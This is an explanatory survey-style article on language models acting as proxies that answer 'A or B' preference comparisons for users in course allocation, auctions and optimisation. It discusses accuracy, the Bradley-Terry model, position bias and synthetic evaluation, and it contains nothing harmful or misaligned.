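# Language models as simulated annotators for pairwise preference queries, and their accuracy over many rounds

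## What it means for a language model to answer for a user

Business schools that assign seats in popular courses have to find out which combination of courses each student would like best. Suppose a student describes her preferences in a paragraph. She wants her classes close together so that she can have a day off, and she prefers laboratory sections in the morning. Two of the courses go well together, and two others overlap heavily, though she needs one of them. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads the paragraph and answers about 300 questions for her, all of the form "schedule A or schedule B?" Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed this arrangement and tested it in simulation in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*.

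A comparison query presents two options for the user to choose between, and a proxy is a model that answers such queries in place of a particular user. A second program uses the answers to estimate what the user, here a student, wants, and picks her schedule based on that estimate. If the proxy often picks the wrong option, she may miss out on a schedule she would have liked. How often does the proxy choose as she would have? Does that rate stay as high over hundreds of queries, when the second program selects the later ones for the information they carry?

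### Why systems ask for comparisons

The obvious alternative is to ask users for numbers. In Course Match, an allocation system used at the Wharton School and Columbia Business School, students enter a value from 0 to 100 for each course and can also enter an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes a lab experiment by Budish and Kessler in which students gave a value to only half of the 25 courses, on average. The average student entered 1.08 of the 300 possible pair adjustments, and the median student entered none. About 16% of students would have preferred a different schedule to the one they got.

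Asking students to put a number on a course schedule is also odd because no money changes hands, so they have no unit like the dollars a bidder uses in an auction. The 2022 design therefore added comparison queries for students to answer themselves, in addition to the form. In simulations, ten of these queries raised the value of the average student's schedule by 7–11%.

People compare items faster than they score them, and usually make fewer mistakes. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers gave numerical answers and others compared pairs. Comparing took less time in all seven tasks (31 seconds against 70 for guessing ages from photographs) and produced fewer errors in six. The exception was judging advertising tag-lines, where the error rate was 44% for comparing and 42% for scoring.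 That task has no right answer, so "error" means disagreement between workers.

Experts show a similar pattern. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Comparing two documents took a median of 1.92 minutes, and scoring one document against a checklist took 4.73 minutes. The comparisons favored the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and the scores did so 54.2% of the time. Length confounds this result, because the documents intended to be better also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues link about 66% of the comparisons' edge over chance to length.

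A single comparison provides at most one bit of information. Choosing five courses out of 25 gives 53,130 possible schedules and about 1.4 billion pairs of schedules. A method doesn't need to ask about every pair, but even a modest number of comparisons tires people. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave around them. Covering every pair of settings required 153 comparisons of robot videos, and participants had finished about 41 when the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes. Giving feedback in their own words took them a little over six minutes. A plain questionnaire took only four, though participants rated it as more mentally and physically demanding. The figures will not apply to a student at a laptop, because these participants had severe motor impairments and the researchers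 had not selected the pairs for their usefulness.

Tired people also answer worse. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator, a person who labels data, as someone who either judges each comparison carefully or flips a coin. An annotator who flips a coin on one query in five and is always right on the rest is right 90% of the time.

### What a proxy promises

With a proxy, the number of answers no longer depends on the user's patience, because the student writes only one paragraph. To get her 300 answers, the school then uses roughly 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of model input and nearly as many of output, according to Soumalias and colleagues. The paragraph can also include preferences that the form has no convenient field for, such as a liking for a whole category of courses.

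Because a paragraph can hold so much information about what a user wants, a system may not need comparisons. Shankar and colleagues leave them out and have a model turn the user's remarks directly into rules for the robot. Course allocation, however, already has working systems that need structured input such as comparisons, and a proxy can produce that input from the user's prose.

Three hundred answers derived from one paragraph hold no more information about this student than the paragraph does. Where she left something out, the model can only guess from what it learned in training about students in general.

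### Utility, ground truth and the Bradley-Terry model

To check a proxy's answers or learn from them, we need a way to write preferences down. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the user likes more. One artificial student in the course experiments valued Course 20 at 117.96 and Course 11 at 40.76. The value of a schedule is the sum of its courses' values, corrected for courses that overlap or complement each other. The utility gap of a query is the difference in true utility between its two options.

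The ground truth is the answer that counts as correct. For an artificial student it is the schedule with the higher utility, and for a real student it is whichever schedule she picks, although people change their minds and sometimes contradict themselves. Proxy accuracy is the share of comparison queries on which the proxy's answer matches the ground truth.

The second program, the learner, is a statistical model that receives the answers and uses them to estimate the user's utility function. A round is one cycle of choosing a query, getting an answer and updating the learner.

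To get from utilities to answers, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a user prefers option A to option B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is the utility function. Say u(A) is 3 and u(B) is 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 3 raises it to 95%. A gap of 0.2 leaves it at 55%, barely better than a coin flip.

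The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of anyone's utility. Soumalias and colleagues point out that this is harmless for assigning courses, because each student gets the attainable schedule with the highest predicted value, wherever the scale starts.

The unit of the utility scale affects how consistent the answers are. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this explicit by multiplying utilities by a constant, β. When two options differ in utility by 1, the better one is chosen 73% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 2. Answers are random when β is zero and approach perfect consistency as β grows.

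The learner uses the formula in reverse, estimating the options' values from the answers. If its current estimates imply a 73% chance of A and the answer is B, training shrinks the gap between the two estimates. This works well when errors cluster where the options are close in value, as Bradley-Terry predicts. But a proxy that overlooks an overlap between two courses can also be wrong when the options are far apart in value, and in the same direction every time those courses come up.

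Another objection is that people do not have utility functions. Shankar and colleagues argue that human preferences are often circular or dependent on context. In their example, a user prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. This rules out adding separate scores for speed and sound, but a utility function that scores each robot as a whole can still give the fast, silent one a low score. A circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, would rule out a utility function because no three scores can be ordered that way.

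### Whose preferences the model stands for

The literature uses "proxy" loosely. In *MirrorBench* (2026), a "user proxy" is a model that plays the user's side of a conversation so that researchers can test a chatbot. "Simulated user" is a better name, because no actual person depends on the model's answers. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) also uses models as simulated users, in place of shoppers in tests of shopping assistants. In the work on comparisons, the experimenter knows the simulated user's preferences because they set them.

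Proxies and simulated users are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same study. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) give every bidder in an auction a model that questions the bidder and then deals with the auctioneer. The bidders in their experiments are also language models, each working from a short description of a person. The course experiments have the same structure. One model turned an artificial student's numerical utilities into a first-person paragraph, and a proxy used that paragraph to answer queries. We can tell the roles apart by imagining that the school put the system into service, since it would keep the proxy and drop the simulated student.

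A judge of general quality differs from a user's proxy because it represents no one in particular. It might, for example, compare two texts and pick the better one. *BED-LLM* (2025) has one model play a film fan from a paragraph about that fan's tastes, while a judge model rates how well the resulting recommendations fit the paragraph. Liu and colleagues note that preference data usually has no true label, because different annotators may legitimately prefer different things, so researchers often check a judge against the majority. But a proxy is wrong if it gives the majority's answer when its own user disagrees.

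Answering for a user is different from reporting the model's own preferences, which researchers study with the same kind of query. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes such as different policies or lives saved in different countries, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. These functions predicted 94% of held-out choices. But when the prompt promised a model an outcome in return for good work, judges preferred work done for one of its favorite outcomes over work done for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time. A model's answers to comparison queries can apparently be coherent without having much influence on what it does elsewhere. Whether a model's own preferences affect the answers it gives for a user is a separate question that bears on bias.

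### From scripted teachers to proxies

Simulated annotators are older than chatbots. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a program learns how to behave from comparisons between short clips of its own behavior, and the annotator who compares them is called a "teacher." Human teachers are too slow for testing one algorithm after another, so researchers wrote scripts that added up a known reward over each clip and chose the clip with the higher total. *B-Pref* (2021) made the scripts more fallible. One of its teachers gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another puts more weight on the end of a clip, and others skip a query or call it a tie. Algorithms that had learned well from correct answers often did poorly with the teachers that made errors. These scripts are still a rough substitute for people. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that on some easy tasks, existing methods did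 better with scripted teachers than with human ones, and warned that tests with scripted teachers can mislead.

Language models took over part of the annotation work in chatbot training in 2022 and 2023. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, a model compared pairs of chatbot answers against written principles, and its choices replaced human judgments about harm as training data. In 2023, Google researchers tried model feedback on text summaries, and a Stanford group released AlpacaFarm, a toolkit in which models imitate human annotators. These models mostly judged answers by a general standard or imitated a pool of annotators, and did not answer for one particular user.

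Meanwhile, social scientists began using models in place of participants in surveys and economic experiments. The proxies for individual bidders and students, which appeared in January and February 2025, combine the two lines of work. A model answers as one specific person, and a learner trains on the answers.

### The loop

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys the wider field of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it will learn from. It describes a common cycle: initialize, query, annotate, train, stop. A language model can do the annotation step in place of a person.

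The student fills in the ordinary course form, making some mistakes, and the learner uses it to make a first estimate of her utility function. An acquisition function, the rule for choosing the next query, then selects two schedules. The proxy gets her paragraph and the two schedules and returns "A" or "B." The learner trains on that answer, which changes its estimate and therefore the next pair of schedules that the rule selects. After about 300 rounds, the querying stops, and the student gets the attainable schedule that the learner rates highest.

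An informative query is one whose answer should greatly reduce the learner's uncertainty or greatly improve its final choice. Such queries may well be hard for the proxy to answer. For example, suppose two schedules both look excellent and differ in one course that the paragraph barely mentions. Comparing them could greatly reduce the learner's uncertainty, but the proxy would have almost no basis for choosing between them. A wrong answer also affects later rounds, because the learner's next estimate, and so its next query, depends on it.

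## From a description of the user to an answered comparison

The course proxy of Soumalias and colleagues answers every query using the same prompt template, which has one blank for the student's description and one for each of the two five-course schedules. The template doesn't include earlier answers, so the model answers the 300th query without seeing its previous 299 answers. If it has already chosen schedule A over B and B over C, nothing in the prompt prevents it from choosing C over A.

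The errors can still be related, because all 300 prompts contain the same description and go to the same model.

### The reasoning template

When Soumalias and colleagues simply asked the model to choose, it often made things up about the courses, especially when the description was long and covered many of them. They therefore wrote a template that makes the model work through the comparison before it answers, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The model fills in five labeled parts:

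1. **Preferences.** It names the courses in each schedule and notes whether the student's liking for each is high, middling or low.
2. **Complements.** It names the courses again and lists those that are worth more together, with a rough size for the benefit.
3. **Substitutes.** It names them a third time and lists those that overlap, with a rough size for the harm.
4. **Reasoning.** In a few sentences, it states which schedule wins on each of these counts and which is better overall.
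5. **Choice.** It names one schedule.

The courses are named again so that they appear right next to where the language model uses them, since it produces text a piece at a time and each piece depends on what came before.

The template also discards information. Its sample wording sorts courses into only three levels, while the simulated student from the previous section had 23 courses in her lowest tier, with values from 40.76 to 56.26. Before accounting for any overlaps, her five favorites from that tier are worth about 68 points more in total than her five least favorite, which is more than the difference between her top course and the best one in the low tier. A proxy that labels all ten courses "low" cannot distinguish between the two sets.

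### Two answers, one right and one wrong

Soumalias and colleagues print two of the proxy's answers in full. In the correct one, schedule A contains courses 1, 9, 12, 22 and 24, and schedule B contains 8, 9, 12, 16 and 22. Both schedules include 9, 12 and 22, so the answer depends on whether 1 and 24 add more than 8 and 16.

The proxy rates course 22 high and course 9 low and finds no stated preference for the rest, so the schedules tie on course ratings. For complements, it finds that A has a significant benefit from taking 12 with 22 and a moderate one from taking 9 with 22, while B has significant benefits from taking 12 with 22 and 9 with 16. Both schedules have the same substitutes, 12 with 22 and 9 with 12. The proxy picks B because it has two significant complements.

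Courses 12 and 22 are now listed both as better together and as worse together, so at least one entry must be wrong. This contradiction doesn't affect the comparison, because both schedules contain the pair. The proxy also failed to give B the same moderate credit as A for containing both 9 and 22. A proxy can therefore answer correctly despite errors about the student's preferences, so its accuracy does not measure how well the model represents those preferences.

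In the incorrect answer, schedule A contains 9, 12, 14, 17 and 21, and schedule B contains 2, 14, 17, 21 and 22. The proxy finds that B wins on preferences, because it has two high-priority courses and A has one. A wins on complements, with two significant pairs against one, and also on substitutes, where its overlap does moderate harm and B's does significant harm. That makes two categories to one, and the proxy picks A. (Two pairs again appear as both complements and substitutes.)

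According to Soumalias and colleagues, the two schedules were almost equal in value and the model simply counted the areas in which each was better. The template may encourage this. It includes an instruction to give the size of each difference, but its sample reasoning has one verdict per category and no indication of how much each category should count. A student who badly wants one course might accept two mild overlaps to get it, and counting would miss that even if the utility gap were large.

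### What moves the accuracy

The template made the biggest measured difference. These are the shares of queries that the proxy answered correctly, where guessing would get 50%:

| Proxy model | Template | Description | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Long | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Long | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Medium, about 180 words | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Short, about 80 words | 68.0% |
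| ChatGPT | Yes | Long, written by Llama | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Long, written by ChatGPT | 72.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Soumalias and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.3% in one place and 71.7% in another for the setup in the second row, so the medium description may not have reduced accuracy. The 12.7-point difference made by the template is far larger than that discrepancy, but the two versions did not answer identical queries, because the learner picks each query based on earlier answers.

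The short descriptions did surprisingly well. The printed example ranks the student's courses but mentions no complements or substitutes. If it is typical, a proxy can answer about two-thirds of the queries correctly from the ranking alone. The last few points of accuracy matter more than they seem to, though, because the gain in the final schedule's value shrank sharply with shorter descriptions.

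Switching from a small open model to ChatGPT barely improved accuracy, but in a pilot with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, accuracy rose above 80%. Soumalias and colleagues stopped the pilot because o1 cost too much. They had already noticed that the smaller models struggled with comparisons that depended on numerical trade-offs, which longer reasoning should help with.

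All of these models are now old. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024 and o1 from September 2024. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives indirect evidence of how much better a current model would do. It tested 21 models as judges of general quality. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o from May 2024 was right 66.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 was right 96.4% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the ground truth is what human experts preferred, the same two models scored 83.2% and 84.9%.

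A student's description settles some course queries but leaves out information needed for others. A current model should make far fewer mistakes than Llama did when the description settles the answer, but better reasoning will help less when the student left something out.

### A record that grows

Unlike the student, who writes her paragraph once, the user in *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps adding remarks. LILO searches for good settings of something that is expensive to test, such as the heating and ventilation of a room. In each trial, it tests a batch of settings, and a language model writes two questions for the user about the results. The user replies in ordinary language, and the model then compares up to 64 pairs of results on the user's behalf. In the experiments, a second model plays the user.

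The prompt for each comparison includes a table of all results so far, every question and reply, and the model's own summary of the replies, which it is told to make as quantitative as possible. The model writes out its reasoning, then returns 0 or 1 for the preferred option and cannot declare a tie.

So this proxy keeps the user's remarks from one trial to the next, but not its own answers. In each new trial, the system discards the old labels and labels pairs again using the fuller record of remarks. If the proxy gets a comparison wrong because the user hasn't yet mentioned noise or drafts, a later trial may correct it. The labels were about 85% accurate in the first trial, but this is hard to compare with the course proxy's 72% because the options here were short rows of numbers.

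Kobalczyk and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and got similar results with two other models, one with only 14 billion parameters. They could not test Llama 3.1 8B, the model the course proxy uses, because it repeatedly failed to follow the required answer format.

They also tried having the model score every result from 0 to 1. Comparisons led to better final choices, much as they tend to with people. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that this test does not isolate the effect of the question format, because switching from scores to comparisons also changed the learner's statistical model and the settings it went on to test.

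### Proxies that bid

The auction proxies of Huang and colleagues produce dollar values. Each auction has six items, such as jams or scooters, which makes 64 possible bundles. The auctioneer proposes a bundle and prices, and the proxy must report whether its bidder is satisfied and send an updated bid if not. The proxy keeps a transcript of its exchanges with the bidder and the auctioneer.

Huang and colleagues built the proxy in stages, which shows where the benefit comes from. Their baseline is a classical algorithm that asks the bidder what particular bundles are worth to her and whether she would prefer another bundle at current prices. It needed about ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% of the highest possible total value. Letting GPT-4o-mini decide what to ask made almost no difference. The number fell to four when the model also estimated the value of every bundle the bidder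 had not discussed, and to two with one open question added at the start.

The speed therefore came mostly from guessing, and the design protects against bad guesses. The proxy multiplies each estimated value by 0.75, because an estimate that is too high can make the bidder pay more than the bundle is worth to her. In a hybrid version, the classical algorithm takes over after ten rounds and the estimates shrink by 5% per round. This version eventually learns the bidder's exact values, but needs roughly ten more interactions than the classical algorithm alone.

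Ford and colleagues found that it matters whether a system asks for a dollar value for each bundle or for a comparison between bundles, even though the dollar values imply an answer to every comparison. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a short description of a user and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One prompt asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. Another showed two priced offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make them equally attractive. Each call was separate, as in the course system, and the researchers averaged 15 calls per question.

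The two methods should give the same difference in value. Depending on the model, they disagreed by more than chance on 42% to 88% of the pairs. In most of these cases the preferred offer was the same, but Claude Opus 4.8 clearly reversed its choice on 6 of 48 pairs and GPT-5.5 on 1 of 48. Ford and colleagues had no real users to check against, so they can't say which method is more accurate.

### Profiles and past choices

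Some prompts describe a type of person by age, job or experience, without any statement from the user, and the model answers as someone of that type might. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) uses personas such as a beginner or a researcher to compare pairs of answers to programming problems. Two models given the same personas chose the same answer a little under 80% of the time. A profile takes little effort to write, but two students with the same profile get the same 300 answers, so it is of little use for finding out how they differ.

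A prompt can instead list choices the user has already made. These are evidence about her in particular, and they can reveal a preference she would not think to mention. But someone has to collect them, which brings back some of the work the proxy was supposed to save. Ford and colleagues mention a compromise for rental listings, in which a model interviews the user to form a first estimate of her preferences and her own comparisons then correct it.

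### When the order of the options matters

All the proxies that answer "A or B" share a weakness called position bias, which is a tendency to favor an option because of its place in the prompt. If a proxy picks the schedule listed first, as A, and picks A again after the two schedules swap places, it has preferred each schedule to the other.

The Bradley-Terry model can accommodate this with one more term, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) builds on:

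P(A preferred to B, with A shown first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B) + γ)))

Here γ is the advantage of being first, and it changes sign when B comes first. If γ is 0.5 and B is better by 0.2, the model picks A 57% of the time when A comes first and 33% when it comes second, so the order decides which option usually wins. If B is instead better by 3, the figures are 8% and 3%, and the order hardly matters. This fits the finding in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is strongest when the options are close in quality.

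Most measurements of position bias come from models judging general quality, and the results vary widely. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for the first position was from one half. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. A low average can also hide position bias, because a lean toward the first option on some queries cancels out a lean toward the second on others.

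Even the direction of the bias can change from task to task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, order affected the same model's verdict on 329 pairs, and on 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second both times.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, partly explain why the order of the options affects a model's choice. They had four models compare summaries of 200 news articles, after trimming the summaries to similar lengths. With no option to call a tie, the models contradicted themselves on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order changed. They usually favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. This held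 in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout.

The course prompt puts the student's description first and schedule A right after it, so a similar effect would favor A. The long template might weaken the effect, but Soumalias and colleagues do not report testing for it.

### Asking twice

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and accept the answer only if it stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a changed answer as a tie. The preference system in *From Weights to Words* (2026) drops changed answers and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the rest.

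An answer that stays the same when the two options are swapped is more reliable, but still often wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same and on 47–51% of those where it changed. The second range has to be near 50%, because when the verdict changes, exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer.

Swapping also doubles the number of queries to the judge. In the same work, a simple classifier used the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict to predict which verdicts would change. A system could use this classifier to decide which pairs to ask about again. A learner that picks its own queries may choose pairs because they are close. If the proxy contradicts itself mostly on close pairs, dropping the contradictory answers removes those queries.

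Repeated sampling means sending the same prompt several times and taking the majority answer. How much it helps depends on why the proxy makes mistakes. If every sample has an independent 72% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 86% of the time. If the proxy instead always gets the same 72% of queries right and the other 28% wrong, the majority is still right 72% of the time.

Current models look closer to the second case. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), GPT-6 Luna made each persona-based choice four times, and all four answers agreed on 73–79% of prompts. Repetition doesn't remove position bias either. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts but were also the most biased toward one position.

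### Letting the proxy call a tie

A proxy that has to choose between two nearly equal schedules may choose by the order in which they appear. Zarei and colleagues therefore let their judges answer "equal" and added a reflection step before the verdict. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between verdicts in the two presentation orders by 44–65%. Disagreements include cases where a judge said "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other, but not cases where it said "equal" both times, which the researchers call stable abstention.

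A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent in this sense, but useless. Zarei and colleagues had no human preferences to compare with, so their result shows that the answers were more consistent, but not necessarily better.

A proxy may answer "equal" because the student is indifferent, in which case the utility gap is small, or because her description contains nothing relevant, in which case the gap could be any size. A learner that treated the second kind of tie as the first would wrongly pull the two estimates together. The course system avoids this problem by forcing a choice. In its printed wrong answer, the two schedules were almost equal, and the proxy chose by counting categories.

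## Checking the answers against a known utility function, and against each other

Soumalias and colleagues could mark that last answer wrong because the student was artificial and they knew her utilities. With a real student, checking all 300 of the proxy's answers would mean asking her the questions that the proxy was supposed to spare her, so researchers often create artificial users whose utilities they know.

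### The synthetic test

The course study ran in four steps:

1. A simulator draws a utility function. It sets a value for each of 25 courses and picks groups of courses that overlap or complement each other.
2. Llama 3.1 8B receives these numbers and writes three first-person paragraphs about them, without stating any exact values.
3. The proxy reads the paragraphs, never the numbers, and answers the comparison queries.
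4. The researchers check each answer against the utilities of the two schedules, which they work out from the original numbers.

This provides a ground truth for any pair of schedules at almost no cost. The simulated students also fill in the course form, and their mistakes there match those of the real students in Budish and Kessler's lab experiment to within 1% in both frequency and severity.

But a writer model produced every description, working from the true utilities rather than the flawed form, so a simulated student who forgets an overlap on the form can still mention it in her description. A real student could easily forget it in both places. This difference favors the proxy, because the study measures the proxy's benefit as an improvement on the form. The writer's prompt also requires it to cover every overlapping and complementary group and explain how much each one matters, which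 is stricter than any instructions a student would get.

### The best score a description allows

Even a proxy that reads a student's description perfectly may not be able to score 100%. One simulated student has two high-priority courses and 23 low-priority courses worth about 41 to 56 points each. If her description named only the tiers, a proxy would have no basis for ranking the 23 low-priority courses against each other.

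We can work out what this costs if we ignore overlaps and complements for a moment. Of her 53,130 possible schedules, 63.3% contain neither high-priority course, 33.3% contain one and 3.3% contain both. More high-priority courses always make a better schedule for her. (The worst schedule with one of them is worth 282.66, and the best with none is worth 277.71.) So the tiers settle every comparison in which the two schedules have different numbers of high-priority courses. If we draw two schedules at random, the numbers are equal 51.3% of the time. The proxy has to guess on those pairs, and half of its guesses will be right. Its best possible accuracy is therefore

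48.7% + (51.3% / 2) = 74.3%

This is close to the 72% that the course proxy achieved, but probably by coincidence, because the learner doesn't choose its pairs at random and the descriptions contain more than tiers. The writer's prompt lists the courses in order of value within each tier, with an instruction to explain them in that order. A proxy could settle many of the remaining pairs by treating a course's position in the text as its rank, but it would have to do so without being told that the order matters. One printed description, for example, lists 23 medium-priority courses in a single sentence and adds only that the student is "not as attached" to them.

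Overlapping courses make the task harder. Taking two courses from one of this student's overlapping groups lowers their combined value by 40%. For Courses 20 and 25, the loss is about 69 points, more than any of her low-priority courses is worth. The writer is allowed to call the pair "suboptimal" but not to give the percentage, so the proxy can't tell whether the overlap cancels out the benefit of an extra high-priority course.

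Soumalias and colleagues did not estimate the ceiling for their descriptions. Their pilot with o1 passed 80%, which suggests that the ceiling is higher than 74%, at least if the pilot used similar descriptions. It could be higher or lower for real students. The simulated courses have numbers instead of titles, so a proxy can't use general knowledge to infer that, say, two statistics courses overlap. A proxy could do this with a real catalog, but a real student would probably also leave more out of the description.

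### Models on both sides

The proxy in this test reads descriptions that a language model wrote, and a model might find its own writing unusually easy to interpret. The results give little sign of this, since ChatGPT did slightly worse on its own descriptions than on Llama's. However, both models write orderly paragraphs that work through the courses group by group. Students may not, so the results may not carry over to descriptions they write.

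The generated descriptions also contain mistakes. One names four overlapping courses, warns against taking "all five," and lists the fifth only in the next paragraph. Another says that Courses 13 and 3 overlap, then adds Courses 2 and 10 to the group without explanation. A short one omits Course 10 altogether. In the long description, the student worries about the "financial burden" of her courses, apparently because the writer mistook the allocation system's artificial budget for real money. (The proxy's prompt tells it to ignore the budget.)

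The published prompt for the writer also contains an error. It introduces complements as courses that "BENEFITS YOU HARMS YOU when taken together." The same words appear in the printed student profile, which suggests that the model actually received them. The line also says "the more the better," and the printed descriptions treat complements as good, so the writer could evidently work out the intended meaning at least some of the time.

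A proxy can interpret a description correctly and still be marked wrong because the description itself is wrong. The test may therefore understate how accurately the proxy interprets descriptions, even though it overstates how complete a student's description would be.

*BED-LLM* uses language models for every role. OpenAI's o3 condenses the real film ratings of 200 people from MovieLens, a standard dataset, into a paragraph for each person that names no films. A questioner model then asks five multiple-choice questions and recommends ten films after each answer. The model that plays the film fan both answers the questions and scores the films.

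The paragraph is the ground truth here. If o3 wrongly writes that someone dislikes musicals, the answers and the scores will both reflect the mistake, so the results won't reveal it. In the course study, such a mistake would show up as wrong answers, because the answers can be compared with the original numbers. Another problem is that the questioner has to predict how a user would reply, which is easier when the user is a copy of the same model. *BED-LLM* does address this by also testing pairs of different models, and its method's advantage was clearest when the two came from different families.

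*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar film profiles, but earlier work had checked that these profiles predict the users' actual ratings. The simulated user replies "I don't know" when the profile doesn't answer a question. Adding this option to the course test would help separate gaps in the description from errors in reading it.

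### Which errors matter

Proxy accuracy counts every query equally. An alternative is to weight each query by its utility gap:

weighted accuracy = total gap on correctly answered queries / total gap on all queries

Suppose a proxy answers four queries with gaps of 2, 3, 5 and 40. If it gets only the first one wrong, its accuracy is 75% and its weighted accuracy is 96%. If it gets only the last one wrong, its accuracy is still 75%, but its weighted accuracy is 20%. Soumalias and colleagues report only unweighted accuracy, so their 72% could come from a proxy that mostly fails on near-ties or from one that sometimes makes serious mistakes.

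*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows how much this can affect a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two answers differ by exactly the utility gap. A wrong answer at a gap of 0.2 is hardly less likely than the right one, so it has little effect on the fitted values, but one at a gap of 3 distorts them much more. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human comparisons exactly 60% of the time but made their errors on different pairs. Rankings got much worse as the errors moved to pairs that were far apart in utility.

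They saw something similar with six real models, which compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Each model judged every pair in both orders. Models that repeated their verdicts more often on the most widely separated quarter of pairs tended to produce final rankings closer to the human one (a correlation of 0.90 over 12 combinations of model and dataset). For the closest quarter of pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which is not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs when the order changed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings were about equally good.

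A school, however, needs to find only one schedule near the top, not rank all 53,130 well. Many schedules near the top may be close in value, so errors on close pairs matter more there than they do for the ranking as a whole.

Soumalias and colleagues measure the learner's ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The proxy's answers raised tau from 0.266 to 0.389, or from about 63% of pairs in the right order to 69%. Among the student's best 10% of schedules, tau rose from 0.121 to 0.283, or from about 56% of pairs to 64%. The learner improved more on these schedules, which matter most, but it still put about 36% of their pairs in the wrong order.

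The measure closest to the student's interests is the true value of the schedule she ends up with. Soumalias and colleagues set this to 100 for the schedule she would get from the form alone:

| Description | Proxy accuracy | Value of final schedule | Share of students better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 72.3% | 119.3 ± 6.5 | 74% |
| Medium | 71.7% | 110.4 ± 8.5 | 58% |
| Short | 68.0% | 106.5 ± 8.3 | 52% |

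The long and medium descriptions led to almost the same accuracy, but the gain from the long descriptions was nearly twice as large. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference. The medium descriptions may also have caused more of the errors that greatly reduce the gain, such as missing a large overlap.

The final value also depends on the baseline, so a proxy can look very useful simply because the form it supplements is bad. When Soumalias and colleagues halved the students' mistakes on the form, the gain from the proxy fell from 19% to 4% and was no longer statistically significant. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so the figures don't show what happens when students compete for places.

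### Does one utility function fit all the answers?

Unlike all of these measures, consistency checks don't need a known utility function, because they compare the proxy's answers with each other. Ford and colleagues ran an unusually thorough consistency check using their two kinds of price question, one about a single item and one about a pair of offers.

The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y. X costs $360 and Y costs $220, so X leaves the user $40 ahead and Y leaves her $80 ahead. If the model is asked directly how much more Y could cost before she stopped preferring it, its answer should be $40. If the answer is $15, the two methods differ by $25. If the answer is that Y would have to be $10 cheaper, they differ on which flight she prefers.

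Ford and colleagues wrote three short user descriptions for each of three domains (flights, apartments and hotels), such as one for a traveler who mainly wants a low fare. The nine resulting groups contain 300 questions, and each model was asked every question 15 times, for a total of 4,500 calls per model. Averaging the 15 answers to each question removes most of the random variation but does not remove stable contradictions.

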